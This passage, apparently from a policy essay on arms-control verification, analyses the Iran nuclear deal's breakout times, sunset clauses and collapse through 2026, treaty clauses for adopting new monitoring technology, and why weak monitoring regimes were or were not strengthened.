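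Before the deal, Iran had roughly 10,000 centrifuges running and several tons of low-enriched uranium. Producing enough material for one bomb would have taken 27.8 × 52, or about 1,450, units of enrichment work. At 0.9 units per centrifuge per year, 10,000 centrifuges could do 9,000 units a year and produce that material in about two months. The official range presumably allowed some time for rearranging the plant.

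The deal allowed Iran to keep 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, which contained only about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235. To produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, known as breakout, Iran would have had to make most of it from natural uranium. That would have raised the enrichment work required to about 4,400 separative work units. The 5,060 permitted centrifuges could do about 4,550 units a year, so breakout would have taken roughly a year.

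The same figures show what happens as the limits expire:

| | Stockpile capped at 300 kg | Stockpile above about 1,250 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges | 12 months | 4 months |
| 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges | 6 months | 2 months |

Under the deal's timetable, Iran could have added centrifuges from January 2026 and built up its uranium stockpile from January 2031, eventually returning to its pre-deal position without breaking any limit. Advanced centrifuges would have made breakout faster still, because each does the work of several IR-1s. Iran could also have shortened the one-year breakout time by reinstalling stored centrifuges, but the IAEA monitored these continuously and would have noticed.

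Breakout time matters because other governments need time to detect a breakout and respond. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium. If inspectors discover a breakout after a month, governments have eleven months to respond under the original limits but only one month once both caps are gone.

### The argument over the sunsets

Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the US Congress in March 2015 that the deal would pave Iran's way to a bomb. Critics like him could argue this even if they expected Iran to comply. Iran could comply for 15 years, improve its centrifuges through permitted research, recover economically, and then build an enrichment industry that could produce a bomb's worth of uranium within weeks. Because all of this would be legal, inspectors would have no violation to report, and more monitoring would not solve the problem.

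Critics could also object that the limits ended on set dates rather than when conditions were met. The preamble expressed the hope that the other parties would "progressively" gain confidence in Iran's programme, but the timetable did not require them to have gained any before the limits ended.

Defenders replied that the deal should be compared with having no deal. Iran was already two to three months from a bomb's worth of uranium in 2015, so the deal had postponed roughly the situation that critics feared for the 2030s. Governments could use the delay to negotiate further limits. If that failed, they would still have their own sanctions and military forces, and they would know much more about Iran's programme.

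Some commitments had no end date. Iran promised never to seek nuclear weapons, and the Additional Protocol would have continued if Iran's parliament had ratified it. Permanent caps on enrichment were probably unobtainable, because Iran regarded the limits as a temporary exception to its rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The deal promised that Iran's programme would eventually be treated like that of any other treaty member without nuclear weapons.

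The defenders have the better case for signing in 2015, since a delay of 10 or 15 years was valuable, but the critics identified a real fault in the design. The negotiators could have made the later limits end only after the IAEA had reached its broader conclusion, rather than on a fixed date. Iran might have refused, fearing that Western governments would press the IAEA to withhold the conclusion forever, but the condition would have given Iran a reason to answer inspectors' questions. An easier improvement would have been to keep the snapback available as long as any major limit was in force.

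### The deal comes apart

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He cited the sunset clauses among his reasons. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. The other participants stayed in, but many foreign companies left Iran to avoid American penalties.

The inequality with false alarms, p > (G + aF)/(G + L), shows why this undermined compliance. Iran now faced American sanctions even though it was complying, so a, the chance of being punished despite complying, was effectively 1. If the loss from that punishment, F, is as large as L, the right-hand side equals 1, and even perfect monitoring gives the state no reason to comply. Iran still had something to lose, because UN and European sanctions had not returned, but the remaining benefits were much smaller.

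Iran waited a year, then exceeded the deal's limits in steps from 2019. In 2020 the Trump administration tried to trigger the snapback, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named the United States as a participant. The attempt failed because almost every other member of the Security Council thought the United States had lost that right by leaving the deal.

In February 2021 Iran also cut back monitoring. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol and giving early notice of new plants. Inspectors also lost access to the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges, so the monitoring of centrifuge parts, which was planned to last 20 years, ended after five. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency has been unable since then to say how many centrifuges Iran has.

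When Transition Day arrived in October 2023, Iran had not ratified the protocol, and the European governments kept the sanctions they had been due to lift. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, found that Iran's capacity to make weapon-grade uranium was still growing that November. By June 2025 Iran had about 9,900 kilograms of enriched uranium, nearly fifty times the deal's cap. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. Enriching one bomb's worth of that material to weapon grade takes about 60 more units of enrichment work, which the 5,060 old centrifuges the deal allowed could do in about five days.

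On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, mainly over undeclared material and activities at several sites. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors.

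A think tank estimates that the June 2025 strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). The strikes also set back verification, as Rauf points out in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025). Inspectors had verified 432.9 of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the attacks, but have verified none of it since.

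### The snapback works, on paper

On 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the power expired, Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, proposed the required resolution to keep the sanctions off, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). It received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (Jewish Virtual Library), too few to pass even without a veto. A week later the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the sanctions until April 2026 (Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025). The old resolutions took effect again at the end of 27 September.

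The procedure had worked as its designers intended. But Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called it an abuse of process and held that Resolution 2231 had ended on schedule. In October Iran announced that it would carry out none of its remaining commitments under the deal, and Russia and China supported its legal position, Iran International reported. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions, but they could decline to enforce them at their ports and banks, so a penalty that is protected from a veto may still depend on the great powers' cooperation.

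### What inspectors can reach in late 2026

On 9 September 2025, while the snapback was under way, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites. But Iran took no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, after the IAEA's Board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium.

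On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its remaining work there. A memorandum to end the war followed in June. It required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The United States said Iran had agreed to invite inspectors back (AFP's *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US*, 2026). Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to go ahead once the two sides had settled the arrangements.

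Five months later they had not settled them. Inspectors have not entered the sites bombed in June 2025, and in the quarter before the Board's November meeting they visited only the Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent and was never the main concern. The IAEA does not know the exact location of the Isfahan enrichment plant or whether it contains nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026). A hidden plant with 500 old centrifuges and access to the uranium enriched to 60 percent could make enough weapon-grade material for a bomb in about seven weeks.

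Satellites only partly make up for the missing inspectors. Commercial images showed vehicles moving regularly near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles carried, so the IAEA asked in February 2026 to check the material, and Iran refused.

Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening more attacks, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked for assurances that the IAEA would keep what it learned confidential. Its ambassador argued that blaming Iran for the lack of monitoring reversed cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military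 threats*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. On 22 November Trump again threatened strikes, in 2027, if talks failed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump threatens new Iran strikes in 2027 if nuclear talks fail*.

Iran's stated fear fits Coe and Vaynman's model well. Inspectors who find the uranium could also reveal where to bomb it, and two rounds of bombing have made that risk much more believable. However, a government that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb would give the same reason for refusing inspections, so Iran's refusal reveals little about its intentions. The IAEA has suggested "technical and gradual measures" for the inspectors' return.

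### Faults of the phasing and faults of the politics

The deal collapsed mainly because of the American withdrawal, Iran's response and the military strikes, not because its limits expired. Every major limit was in force when the United States withdrew. In June 2025 the cap on centrifuges still had seven months to run, and the caps on enrichment level and stockpile had more than five years. Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent by breaking its commitments before they expired.

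The sunset clauses made the deal easier to attack in Washington, because the limits came closer to expiring each year. But Trump also objected that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad, so he might well have rejected even a version with permanent limits.

The provisional first eight years also look like a weakness, since both sides withdrew their main concessions during that period. Yet Iran might have stopped applying the Additional Protocol even if it had ratified it earlier. In July 2025 it enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, even though its basic safeguards agreement was fully binding. An act of Congress would probably have protected the American concessions better than waivers did. But Congress had been hostile to the deal from the start, and the deal might never have taken effect if it had needed congressional approval in 2015.

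The clearest harm from the phasing came in the autumn of 2025. The snapback took 30 days and the power to use it expired on 18 October, so the European governments had to act by mid-September or lose it. That deadline fell just as the IAEA was negotiating the inspectors' return. Without the deadline, the Europeans could have waited to see whether Iran would carry out the Cairo agreement. Iran might still have refused access to the bombed sites, but they could have continued to use the threat of snapback in negotiations.

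## Clauses that commit parties to future verification technology

The Iran deal let inspectors bring in new instruments without negotiating a new agreement each time. Few other agreements go that far. Some upgrade clauses only oblige governments to do research together, or to discuss new technology when they review the treaty. The table gives examples, starting with the weakest commitment.

| What the parties promise | Example | Who can stop a new tool |
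|---|---|---|
| To examine new methods together | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, Article IV | Any party, if the tool needs an amendment |
| To consider new technology at reviews | Biological Weapons Convention, Article XII | Any party, because reviews work by consensus |
| To let a treaty body make technical changes | Chemical Weapons Convention | Just over a third of the members voting |
| To let a treaty body make technical changes | Open Skies Treaty | Any party |
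| To admit tools once an agency approves them | Iran deal, Annex I | The agency, or Iran by breaking its promise |

### A promise to examine

Article IV of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty commits each party to cooperate in improving verification, including by examining "additional monitoring technologies such as electromagnetic pulse monitoring or satellite monitoring". A nuclear explosion emits an electromagnetic pulse, which is a burst of radio waves.

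Electromagnetic pulse monitoring and satellite monitoring were already known in 1996, so the clause mostly postponed a decision about them. The Geneva scientists had listed electromagnetic pulses as a means of detection in 1958, and the United States had used satellites to look for nuclear explosions since 1963.

It also requires very little. The parties examine new methods "with a view to developing, when appropriate, specific measures", and the measures enter the treaty only "when agreed". A government could attend every study, conclude each time that no measure was appropriate, and still comply.

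If the parties agreed on a measure, the procedure would depend on what it changed. The operational manuals, which guide how the verification system is run, are the easiest to change. The 51-member Executive Council can approve changes to them with 34 votes. Changing the number or location of stations takes longer and needs the consent of the states directly affected. The Council has 90 days to make a recommendation, and a change it supports passes if no party objects within the next 90 days. If a party objects, the parties decide at their next conference, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus.

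The parties could add a 61st infrasound station by the technical procedure, but adding a new monitoring technology, such as a receiver for electromagnetic pulses, requires a full amendment. An amendment passes at a special conference if a majority of all parties vote for it and none vote against it. It takes effect once every state that voted for it has ratified it, and then binds all parties, including those that abstained. In a treaty with 180 parties, at least 91 would have to vote for the amendment and ratify it, and each additional vote in favor would require another ratification, which could delay it further.

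The parties cannot begin this process until the treaty enters into force. The network still uses the four technologies that negotiators chose in 1996. The treaty permits national technical means, so governments can use their own satellites to judge compliance, but they don't have to share the data.

### A promise to consider

A duty to consider new technology has a much longer record. Article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention requires reviews to "take into account any new scientific and technological developments". The parties have held reviews since 1980, but they have not agreed on binding verification, and they have not systematically reassessed the tools for it since VEREX.

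Article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention verification, so the parties can satisfy it by discussing only advances in biology. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has a similar clause for a review ten years after it enters into force. It also requires the annual conference of its members to consider scientific developments, but neither the review nor the conference can take place until the treaty is in force.

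### Technical changes without ratification

The technical procedure in the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty closely follows one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The convention's procedure lets members update its detailed annexes without asking every parliament to ratify the change. If no member objects, a change takes about a year. The Council has up to 90 days to make a recommendation, members have 90 days to object, and the change normally takes effect 180 days later.

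Members used this procedure after the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents to the list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. After an objection, the proposal went to the members' conference, which adopted it in November 2019, and it took effect in June 2020. The objection delayed the change by several months but could not block it.

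The change affected what states must declare and left inspectors' detection methods as they were. Inspectors' instruments are on a separate list that the conference approves, so a new instrument can be added without changing the annexes. The procedure cannot alter the rules for challenge inspections, in which one member demands a short-notice visit to a site in another. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty likewise excludes its rules for on-site inspections from its equivalent procedure, so both treaties make their most intrusive form of verification the hardest to change.

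### Fourteen years to a digital camera

Under the Open Skies Treaty, members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military sites, and both sides receive copies of the images. The treaty took effect in January 2002, ten years after it was signed. It allowed still and video cameras, infrared scanners and radar, but limited how much detail each could record.

Article IV of the Open Skies Treaty leaves decisions about new kinds of sensor and improvements to existing ones to the Open Skies Consultative Commission, in which every member takes part. These decisions do not count as amendments, so they need no ratification. But the commission decides by consensus, so any one of the 34 members could block a change.

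A German company presented a large digital camera for aerial mapping in 2000, according to Spitzer's *Cooperative transparency* (2019). The commission's working group on sensors was inactive then, as it had last met in 1997 and did not restart until February 2005. Those dates come from a presentation to members in the *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010) by the OSCE, the European security organisation that hosts the commission.

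Several of the commission's technical rules were due to expire at the end of 2005, which probably helped to revive the group. It tested new procedures in workshops and trial flights before writing them into rules, and in 2008 it invited seven manufacturers to show their products. In May 2010 the commission approved digital cameras under the treaty's existing category of video cameras, so it didn't have to create a new one. By then the members had little choice, because Kodak had announced that two of the three films it made for Open Skies were no longer available.

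Members still had to certify each camera. Progress was slow, partly because a dispute between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus's application to join paralysed the commission from January 2011 to July 2012. Russia presented the first digital system in 2013, and 58 representatives of 22 states took part in its certification that September, according to Interfax's *Russian Open Skies inspectors to test new optical-electronic system in Danish mission* (2013).

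The United States then withheld its signature for eight months. Spitzer reports that some American agencies suspected the camera could gather more information than film. The United States had approved the camera by early June 2014, according to TASS's *US certifies Russia’s new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights*, and Russia first used it on an Open Skies mission that July.

The same problem returned in 2018 with a newer Russian aircraft. The head of the American delegation refused to sign after 22 members had certified the aircraft, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Russian Plane Permission for Reconnaissance Flights, Official Says*. The United States approved it later that month, and a US official told the Senate that the government had needed to consult more technical experts, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*.

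Infrared sensors took even longer. The treaty allowed members to use them freely from 2006, and the working group finished new rules for them in 2007. By 2019 Germany had fitted the first modern infrared cameras to an Open Skies aircraft. It could not certify them because the earlier rules for infrared scanners had lapsed and the commission had not agreed on new ones. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

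### Tools admitted in advance

Annex I of the Iran deal, which the UN Security Council published with Resolution 2231, has much firmer wording. For at least 15 years, Iran "will permit" the IAEA to use online enrichment measurement, electronic seals that report their own status, and "other IAEA approved and certified modern technologies". Iran has no vote on which technologies the IAEA approves.

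The clause limits new tools to those that serve the deal's specified verification measures and follow accepted IAEA practice. The seals report to inspectors within nuclear sites, and instruments send their recordings to an IAEA workspace at the same site. The text does not require Iran to let either transmit data abroad.

The IAEA installed its online enrichment monitor at the Natanz plant by January 2016, six months after the parties concluded the deal. The device sits on a pipe that carries uranium gas from the centrifuges. One detector measures gamma rays from uranium-235. Other sensors measure the gas's pressure and temperature, which the device uses to calculate the total amount of uranium. If 3.5 of every 100 grams of uranium in the pipe are uranium-235, the enrichment level is 3.5 percent, just under the deal's cap. According to the IAEA, sampling by hand could take three weeks or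 more, mostly because inspectors had to ship the samples to Austria.

The monitor may also have been easier to accept because it did not need to be near the centrifuges. Its designers meant it to be installed outside the centrifuge halls, according to *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*. They mention easier installation and maintenance as advantages, but this placement probably also limits what inspectors learn about the centrifuges.

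Six months is impressive, but the IAEA had already planned such a device and could build on earlier prototypes. The agreement named both the monitor and the seals, and inspectors were using both in 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA issues first Iran verification report*. This case shows that a state can agree in advance to admit a nearly finished tool, but it is much weaker evidence that the broader phrase about "modern technologies" would have secured access for a tool nobody had foreseen.

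Iran was also under unusual pressure. It accepted the instruments in return for sanctions relief, and it was the only state that had to admit them, whereas each Open Skies member had to accept over its own territory any camera that it approved. The Iran deal was a political commitment rather than a treaty, so its firm wording did not make it hard to abandon. Iran stopped applying the technology provisions in February 2021, along with other monitoring.

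The Additional Protocol on nuclear safeguards has a similar clause that is legally binding. States must let inspectors take environmental samples across a wide area, but only after the IAEA's Board has approved the method and its procedures. The Board adopted the protocol in 1997 and has apparently never approved them. A state can therefore consent to a method in advance without inspectors ever gaining the right to use it.

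### Consenting to an unknown instrument

A treaty binds a state because the state has agreed to it, and it is hard to agree to a verification tool that nobody has built, because a parliament cannot judge what the tool will reveal or cost. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states accept monitoring only if what it reveals stays below a maximum, and a state that promises to accept any future tool gives up control over that maximum. But promising to accept only the tools it later approves adds little, because the state could approve them without the promise.

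One solution is a performance standard, which specifies what a tool may reveal instead of naming the tool. Open Skies cameras may not record detail finer than 30 centimetres on the ground. For a digital camera, this roughly means that each pixel must cover at least 30 centimetres. If the pixels are p metres wide, the lens has a focal length of f metres and the aircraft flies at a height of H metres, each pixel covers pH/f metres of ground. The lowest permitted height is therefore

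H = 0.3f/p.

Members can replace their cameras without renegotiating the limit, because a sharper camera is legal as long as it is flown higher. Germany's new cameras had pixels 4.6 millionths of a metre wide. With a 90-millimetre lens, their minimum height is about 5,870 metres, the height Germany planned for its high-altitude cameras. With a 23-millimetre lens, it is 1,500 metres.

The American agencies that objected to Russia's camera lost the argument because a 30-centimetre limit allows the same detail on film or in digital form. But they had reason to object, because digital cameras also recorded colour, and some recorded near-infrared light, which can reveal camouflage made of dying vegetation. A standard that limits only one property of a sensor can let it become more revealing in other ways. The limit can also become outdated. By 2019 the best commercial satellites could match the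 detail in Open Skies images, although the flights could still be cheaper and their images were harder to dispute.

Joint certification can ease the fear that an instrument does more than its owner admits. Under the Open Skies Treaty, the owner ran test flights and handed over documentation on the sensors and software. Other members then watched a demonstration, raised questions and attended a final test. On real flights, inspectors from the observed country checked the aircraft's height, and both sides supervised the copying of images and the erasure of raw data. This process gives a suspicious government good reason to trust a foreign camera, but if every member must sign, any one of them can delay approval. Requiring members to submit and explain any objections by a deadline would have limited delays while keeping most of the benefit.

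The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties use default adoption, under which a technical change passes unless a government objects. A government therefore can't block a change by doing nothing. This works best when a vote can override an objection, as in both treaties. Without such a vote, an objection is still a veto, although the government has to use it openly. Governments probably accept the override because it applies only to technical changes, so extending it to new kinds of monitoring would be much harder.

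Negotiators can also decide in advance what happens if a deadline passes without agreement. Under the Iran deal, the IAEA could ask to visit an undeclared site if Iran's explanations did not resolve its concerns. If Iran and the IAEA had not agreed on a solution within 14 days, the deal's Joint Commission had seven days to advise on one, and Iran had three more days to carry it out. Five of the commission's eight members could decide, so Iran, Russia and China could not block the others. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union had only four votes and needed a fifth from Iran, Russia or China.

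A deadline can make matters worse if nothing replaces the rule that expires. The expiry dates on Open Skies rules encouraged members to update them, but when the infrared rules lapsed, Germany had cameras it could not certify. The commission could have avoided this by keeping the old rules in force until it adopted new ones. It could also have let members provisionally use any new sensor that passed the agreed tests. A government opposed to the sensor would then have had to persuade the others to reject it.

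## When weak monitoring was strengthened and when it stayed weak

The table compares the main cases. Its last column shows whether monitoring improved under the original obligation or came with a new treaty.

| Agreement and year signed | First monitoring | Stronger monitoring | Trigger | Same obligation or new treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Each state's own sensors | From October 1963, through better sensors only | The Joint Chiefs' price for supporting the treaty | Same obligation, no new access |
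| Nuclear safeguards, 1968 (model agreement 1972) | Inspectors at declared sites | 1992 to 1997 | Discovery of Iraq's secret programme | Same obligation, with an optional protocol |
| SALT I, 1972 | Satellites | 1987 (INF) and 1991 (START I) | Gorbachev's change of policy | New treaties with new limits |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A right to complain | None, apart from voluntary declarations | Defectors and Iraq prompted talks, which failed | Same obligation, still unverified |
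| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Distant seismometers | 1990 | American refusal to ratify, then Soviet openness | Same obligation, with a new protocol |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | An experimental seismic network | Steadily since 1996 | A construction plan in the treaty | Same obligation, not yet in force |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Close inspection | None, and Iran cut access in 2021 | American withdrawal in 2018 | Neither |

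Only nuclear safeguards and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty gave inspectors new rights to check an obligation that states had already accepted. The Additional Protocol came 25 years after the model safeguards agreement, and the threshold treaty's new protocol came 16 years after the treaty. START I introduced inspections of long-range missiles 19 years after SALT I, but it also set new limits. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty's monitoring network grew sooner because scientists had spent two decades designing it before any state signed. Its growth is better evidence that governments can carry out a plan than that they can repair weak monitoring afterwards.

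### Causes that also appear in the failures

Better technology alone can't explain much about why some monitoring was strengthened and some stayed weak, because it was available in nearly every case. Investigators of biological weapons gained genetic tracing and sharper satellite images, but no right to enter a laboratory. In arms control, satellites even let governments postpone the question of inspectors. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, credits reconnaissance satellites with a key role there, partly because they reduced the need for costly and controversial inspections. Technology probably mattered most to the safeguards reform, where dust sampling let inspectors learn far more from each visit, but they still needed permission to visit.

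A change of leadership looks more important. Gorbachev's rise preceded both START I and the threshold treaty's new protocol. But both resulted from the same event, so they are weaker evidence than two independent successes. The Soviet opening also did little for the Biological Weapons Convention. The secret weapons programme continued under Gorbachev, and the visits that Yeltsin's government accepted stopped within a few years. Nuclear safeguards improved even though Saddam Hussein stayed in power.

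A public failure in Iraq clearly started the safeguards reform. The Biological Weapons Convention suffered a worse failure, yet governments spent the next decade on studies and negotiations without reaching any agreement. One difference is that the remedy was obvious in Iraq, where inspectors had been visiting the right site and needed to enter the next building. No single right of access would have exposed the Soviet germ programme so reliably. Even a perceived failure can have an effect, as when the Threshold Test Ban Treaty got its protocol after years of American accusations of Soviet violations that were probably wrong.

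Joint experiments preceded both successful and failed negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's explosions in 1988 and signed a protocol two years later. The Netherlands, Canada and Britain also got encouraging results from trial inspections at biological plants, but the biological weapons talks collapsed. The choice of participants may explain the different outcomes. The 1988 experiment involved the two rivals and the test sites in dispute, whereas the biological trials took place at cooperative plants in friendly countries. The 1988 experiment may also have been more a result of the new Soviet policy than a separate cause of the protocol.

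Among the treaties with worldwide membership, having a standing body with staff and a budget best matches the outcomes. Nuclear safeguards and the comprehensive test ban each had one, and their monitoring improved. The Biological Weapons Convention had none until 2006 and now has four staff, and its monitoring stayed weak. But with only three treaties, there is a one-in-three chance that the one without a proper body would be the one whose monitoring stayed weak, even if such bodies made no difference. Governments may also fund such bodies mainly where they already want verification. Washington and Moscow agreed to inspections without an international inspectorate, and the IAEA could not keep its inspectors in Iran despite having staff and a budget.

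A deadline in a treaty forces governments to make a decision, but not necessarily to improve monitoring. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* explains that the treaty's own terms put the question of extending it on the agenda in the mid-1990s. Its members made it permanent in 1995. The approaching decision may have encouraged the early safeguards reforms, but the IAEA's Board adopted the Additional Protocol two years after the deadline. SALT I's freeze was due to end after five years, and its successor came late and did not provide for inspectors. New START expired without a replacement.

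### Bargaining power after signing

None of these six causes separates the successes from the failures. Monitoring may instead improve when a government that wants it still has something to withhold. The United States had this advantage with the threshold treaty because it had not ratified it. Van der Vink and Paine point out that the treaty still restrained both sides. Under international law, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose unless it has made clear that it won't ratify. The United States could therefore benefit from the limit while it bargained over the protocol.

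In the safeguards reform, the nuclear-weapon states could at least offer to accept some of the new measures themselves, which gave them leverage that advocates of biological inspections lacked.

This explanation comes from the same few cases it explains, so those cases can't test it. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is also a counterexample. The United States has withheld ratification for thirty years without gaining any extra monitoring rights, perhaps because its objections were never only about monitoring.

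### Few cases and missing treaties

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of six or seven causes, especially when the causes changed together. Every right of access that governments added after a weak start dates from 1987 to 1997, during the end of the Cold War and its aftermath. In that decade Soviet policy changed, the superpowers ran joint experiments, demand for new warheads fell, and the Security Council could act against Iraq. If that period was exceptional, the cases are closer to one success than to several.

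The table also leaves out agreements that nobody signed because one side demanded verification first. Suppose governments later strengthened four out of ten weak agreements. That would favour signing early if governments that held out for inspectors got them in two cases out of ten, but not if they got them in seven. Nobody has a complete list of the cases in which governments held out. Some of those attempts failed, such as the full test ban Kennedy wanted.

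At least one attempt to hold out for strong verification succeeded. Diplomats separated chemical weapons from biological ones around 1971 and kept negotiating until they had a treaty with inspectors in 1993. As Wasil and colleagues describe, a member can request a challenge inspection that starts within 12 hours of notice, and the inspected state cannot refuse it. Holding out took 21 years, counting from the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Strengthening the weakly monitored agreements took about as long, and in the meantime no treaty banned chemical stockpiles. The comparison therefore favours signing early if the early limit does some good and doesn't make inspections harder to get later. The Biological Weapons Convention may meet neither condition.

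### Whether shallow agreements deepen

Environmental treaties provide a larger sample. Downs describes a school of thought that recommends starting with nearly universal membership, few firm targets, near-unanimous decisions and no coercive enforcement. Its supporters expect that governments will want more ambitious rules over time if they meet regularly and share information.

Downs and his colleagues David Rocke and Peter Barsoom scored 50 multilateral environmental agreements for depth, meaning how much each had changed states' behaviour since signing. Fourteen were soft agreements, which had started with all the features that the school recommends. Seven stricter agreements had started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, then admitted other states over time. The median strict agreement was 53 percent deeper than the median soft one, and nearly a third of the soft agreements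 appeared to have achieved nothing. Membership of the strict agreements also grew by an average of 308 percent, to about four times its original size.

This is a serious warning against relying on discussion to deepen an agreement, but weaker evidence for strict clubs. Downs himself calls the depth scores crude. The comparison allowed for differences in size, but states that set up a strict club probably cared more about the problem from the start. More than two-thirds of the soft agreements did achieve something. The scores measure changes in behaviour, so they don't show whether monitoring improved.

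Gilligan (2004) disputes the idea that the great postwar economic institutions began with a select membership. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, admitted India in 1948, when India was among the most protectionist states in the world. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* cites evidence that agreements with broader membership were, if anything, deeper on paper when they began. It adds that a trade-off between breadth and depth could still develop as more states join.

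The Biological Weapons Convention resembles the soft model in its broad membership, consensus rule and reliance on consultation, but its ban is absolute, so it better fits what Downs calls a mismatch between depth and enforcement. His examples include ambitious fishing agreements with weak enforcement and the old trade rules, under which the losing side could veto a ruling. Violations were frequent under both. Across the 50 environmental agreements, deeper ones tended to have stronger enforcement (correlation 0.74). The deterrence inequality predicts this, because deeper limits usually make cheating more rewarding.

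Good compliance can therefore be misleading. Some researchers had found that states generally comply with treaties despite little enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom objected in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states easily comply with treaties that ask little of them. The Limited Test Ban Treaty is a partial example, since the superpowers largely complied with it while continuing to test underground, which it did not ban.

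Downs doubts that starting with a small, strict group would suit security agreements, because an agreement that leaves out reluctant states may accomplish almost nothing. US–Soviet arms control avoided this problem because it included the two states that mattered most. If friendly governments had formed a group to inspect one another's germ laboratories, it would have left out the governments they feared.

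### Agreements with end dates

An end date might make weak monitoring easier to improve, because the parties have to bargain again. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) draws on a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. More than half had an end date, and the parties often followed one temporary agreement with another.

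Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, explains end dates as insurance against later events that could change what states gain from an agreement. States may refuse an indefinite commitment but may accept the same terms for a few years. Her example is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to fix their dominant shares, while African countries expected their own production to grow. A temporary agreement let both groups sign. They renegotiated the quotas three times, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

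A secretive government might accept inspectors for five years but not forever. A government that wants inspectors might accept weak monitoring for five years if it could then refuse to renew the agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention has no end date, so its supporters never had the chance to refuse renewal.

But renegotiation can weaken monitoring too. When START I expired, its successor dropped the permanent monitors at missile plants. Koremenos's sample shows that governments often replace temporary agreements, but not that the replacements are better verified. In one mildly encouraging example she gives, the United States and Taiwan made four successive agreements on sales of surplus food between the 1950s and 1967, and the terms became more precise over time. But neither government had much reason to hide anything about food sales.

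She also warns against treating permanence as a sign of serious commitment, since a state may accept a permanent treaty because it demands little. Existing treaties can also affect the choice of duration, according to *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements*. Iran's insistence on its rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty affected the choice of duration for the nuclear deal.

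Few permanent treaties are hard to leave. In the same sample, 70 percent of agreements had withdrawal clauses and 19 percent had escape clauses, which excuse a party from an obligation in certain circumstances. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found only 13 agreements with no end date and neither type of clause. A government that wants better monitoring could in principle threaten to leave, but the threat is convincing only if the government would rather lose the treaty's limit than keep it unverified.

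The sample also shows how unusual the biological convention is. Koremenos (2020) reports in *The Continent of International Law* that just over half of the agreements in the sample provide for some kind of monitoring. Among disarmament agreements, 63 percent give an intergovernmental organisation a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

### From Vienna to Montreal

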